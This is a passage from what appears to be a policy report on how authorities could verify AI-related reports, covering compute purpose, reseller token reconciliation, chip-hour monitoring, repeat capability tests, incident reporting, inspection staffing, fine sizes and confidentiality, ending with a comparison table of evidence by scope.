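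The firm also advises sellers not to rely on a signed declaration. The declaration and its supporting documents should give a verifiable explanation for anything suspicious.

Purpose is much harder to establish than ownership. AnJie Broad suggests finding out who asked for the training, who decides what the model will do, who receives it and whether anyone resells the computing power. These are the right questions, but the customer supplies most of the answers. A data centre operator can see that E is using 700 chips around the clock and may be able to tell that E is training a model, but not what the model is for or who will get it. An API provider sees the requests but may not know who is making them. In June, for example, Anthropic couldn't separate its foreign users from its American ones at short notice.

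Intermediaries add to the uncertainty. Ansari notes in *Beyond Training* that a model's developer, the company that provides it as a service and the person who uses it are often all different. Suppose a software company in Dublin builds a legal research tool on D's model and sells it to 400 law firms in 30 countries. D has one very heavily used account in Ireland, so its report would make the Dublin company look like an important AI user and omit the law firms.

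A rule could require resellers to report too. The tokens that the Dublin company sold to its customers, plus those it used itself, should add up to the tokens that D billed it for. An authority could find gaps by comparing these totals, without reading anyone's questions. The same method works for rented chips, with chip-hours in place of tokens. It becomes less reliable with each additional intermediary, especially one in a country that doesn't require reports.

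Data centres can already do some of this checking. Ansari describes a proposal in which a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and issues a warning when the total reaches preset fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider doesn't need access to the customer's data or code, but it sees only what the customer rents from it. Ansari rates customer checks as "near-term" rather than usable now, largely because providers would have to coordinate with one another.

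### Accounts, tests and incidents

A spending or revenue threshold is the easiest for an ordinary regulator to check, because a large company already has auditors and files tax returns. The regulator can use the accounts to confirm that D spent $1 billion, but not to judge how good its models are.

Officials can check test results by repeating the tests, if the developer gives them the same model version, harness and budget. If D reports that its model completed 31 hacking tasks and government testers get it to complete 45, D's report was wrong or its testers didn't try hard enough. Ansari cites a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits. The highest includes short-notice inspections and continuous monitoring to detect active deception, but its designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

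When an incident has a victim outside the company, the victim can report it too. Hugging Face announced the July break-in before OpenAI did, so officials would have heard about it even if OpenAI had stayed silent. For incidents that stay within the company, and for ordinary internal use, officials would have to rely on inspections, the developer's own logs and employees who are willing to talk. Five of the eight sets of treaty proposals include protection for whistleblowers.

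### Inspectors and fines

The number of people an authority needs depends heavily on the scope of the rules. One team of inspectors could spend three weeks a year at each of the 15 companies that BIS expected its 2024 proposal to cover. The same team, working for a treaty body, would need between 6 and 25 years to spend one week at every data centre above 10 megawatts. An authority could not inspect millions of API accounts, so it would have to check a small sample.

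BIS may already have too few staff to enforce its existing rules. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce office (2026) reports that the bureau sought to strengthen enforcement generally in its 2027 budget request. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) asks whether better enforcement of the earlier controls would have achieved as much as the new licence requirements. BIS hasn't published country-by-country evidence that would answer this.

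Penalties can make up for infrequent inspections only if they are large. Rahman notes that the maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1 million. At the assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, D's cluster costs $200,000 an hour, so the maximum fine equals the cost of running it for five hours. If D thought it had a one-in-five chance of being caught, the expected fine for a false report would be at most the cost of one hour. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, is a much stronger deterrent. For a company with $10 billion in turnover, it would be $300 million, more than D's training run cost.

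For a data centre abroad, losing its supplier would often be worse than paying a fine. AnJie Broad warns that a centre that keeps serving restricted customers without a licence after the 90-day grace period may lose its chip supply or be added to the Entity List, the American list of organisations under special export restrictions. The Chinese ministry's answers about the interim registration don't mention a penalty for failing to register.

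### Who may see the reports

Besides the risk of theft by spies or rivals, collecting this information could threaten personal privacy and concentrate power in whoever controls it, according to Ansari. An oppressive government could misuse a chip registry, for example. Large developers might also gain influence over the regulator and use its rules to hold back smaller rivals. Sending European customers' records to an American agency would raise further problems under EU privacy law.

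Complete secrecy would prevent outsiders from finding mistakes in the reports. Epoch could trace most of the world's AI chips because companies, planning offices and satellite operators had published enough information. A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals, such as the number of reported chips in each country, and keep the names and locations confidential.

Officials can also compare reports without reading everything in them. An authority needs only E's company registration number and two usage totals, not E's questions, code or training data, to discover that E is both a heavy user of D's API and a tenant with 700 chips. If D and the data centre report to different governments, those governments would have to agree to exchange at least these three items.

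The table compares the scopes by the evidence that an authority could use to check them.

| Scope | Evidence available | Main source of error | Effect on apparent capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exports of weights | Contracts, payments, ownership records and audits | Exporters wrongly decide that a transfer isn't covered | Hides it |
| Chips and clusters | Sales records, satellite images, electricity use and inspections | Small sites are hard to find, and some declared chips sit idle | Hides it at small sites, overstates it where chips are idle |
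| Training runs | Estimates from chips and time, and the developer's logs | Nobody outside knows the utilisation or what else the chips were doing | Hides it if officials accept a low declaration, overstates it if they assume full use |
| Hosted compute | Invoices, ownership records and chip-hours | The tenant may be working for someone else | Hides the end user's, overstates the tenant's |
| Hosted model access | Account, payment and ownership records | Resellers stand between the provider and the user | Hides the end user's, overstates the reseller's |
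| Developer's size | Audited accounts and tax returns | Money is a poor guide to the quality of a model | Hides efficient developers', overstates wasteful ones' |
| Tested capability | Repeat tests by officials | Weak harnesses, small budgets or half-hearted testing | Hides it |
| Incidents | Victims, logs and employees | Nobody notices the incident, or it stays within the company | Hides it |
| Internal use | Inspections, logs and employees | The developer holds nearly all the evidence | Hides it |
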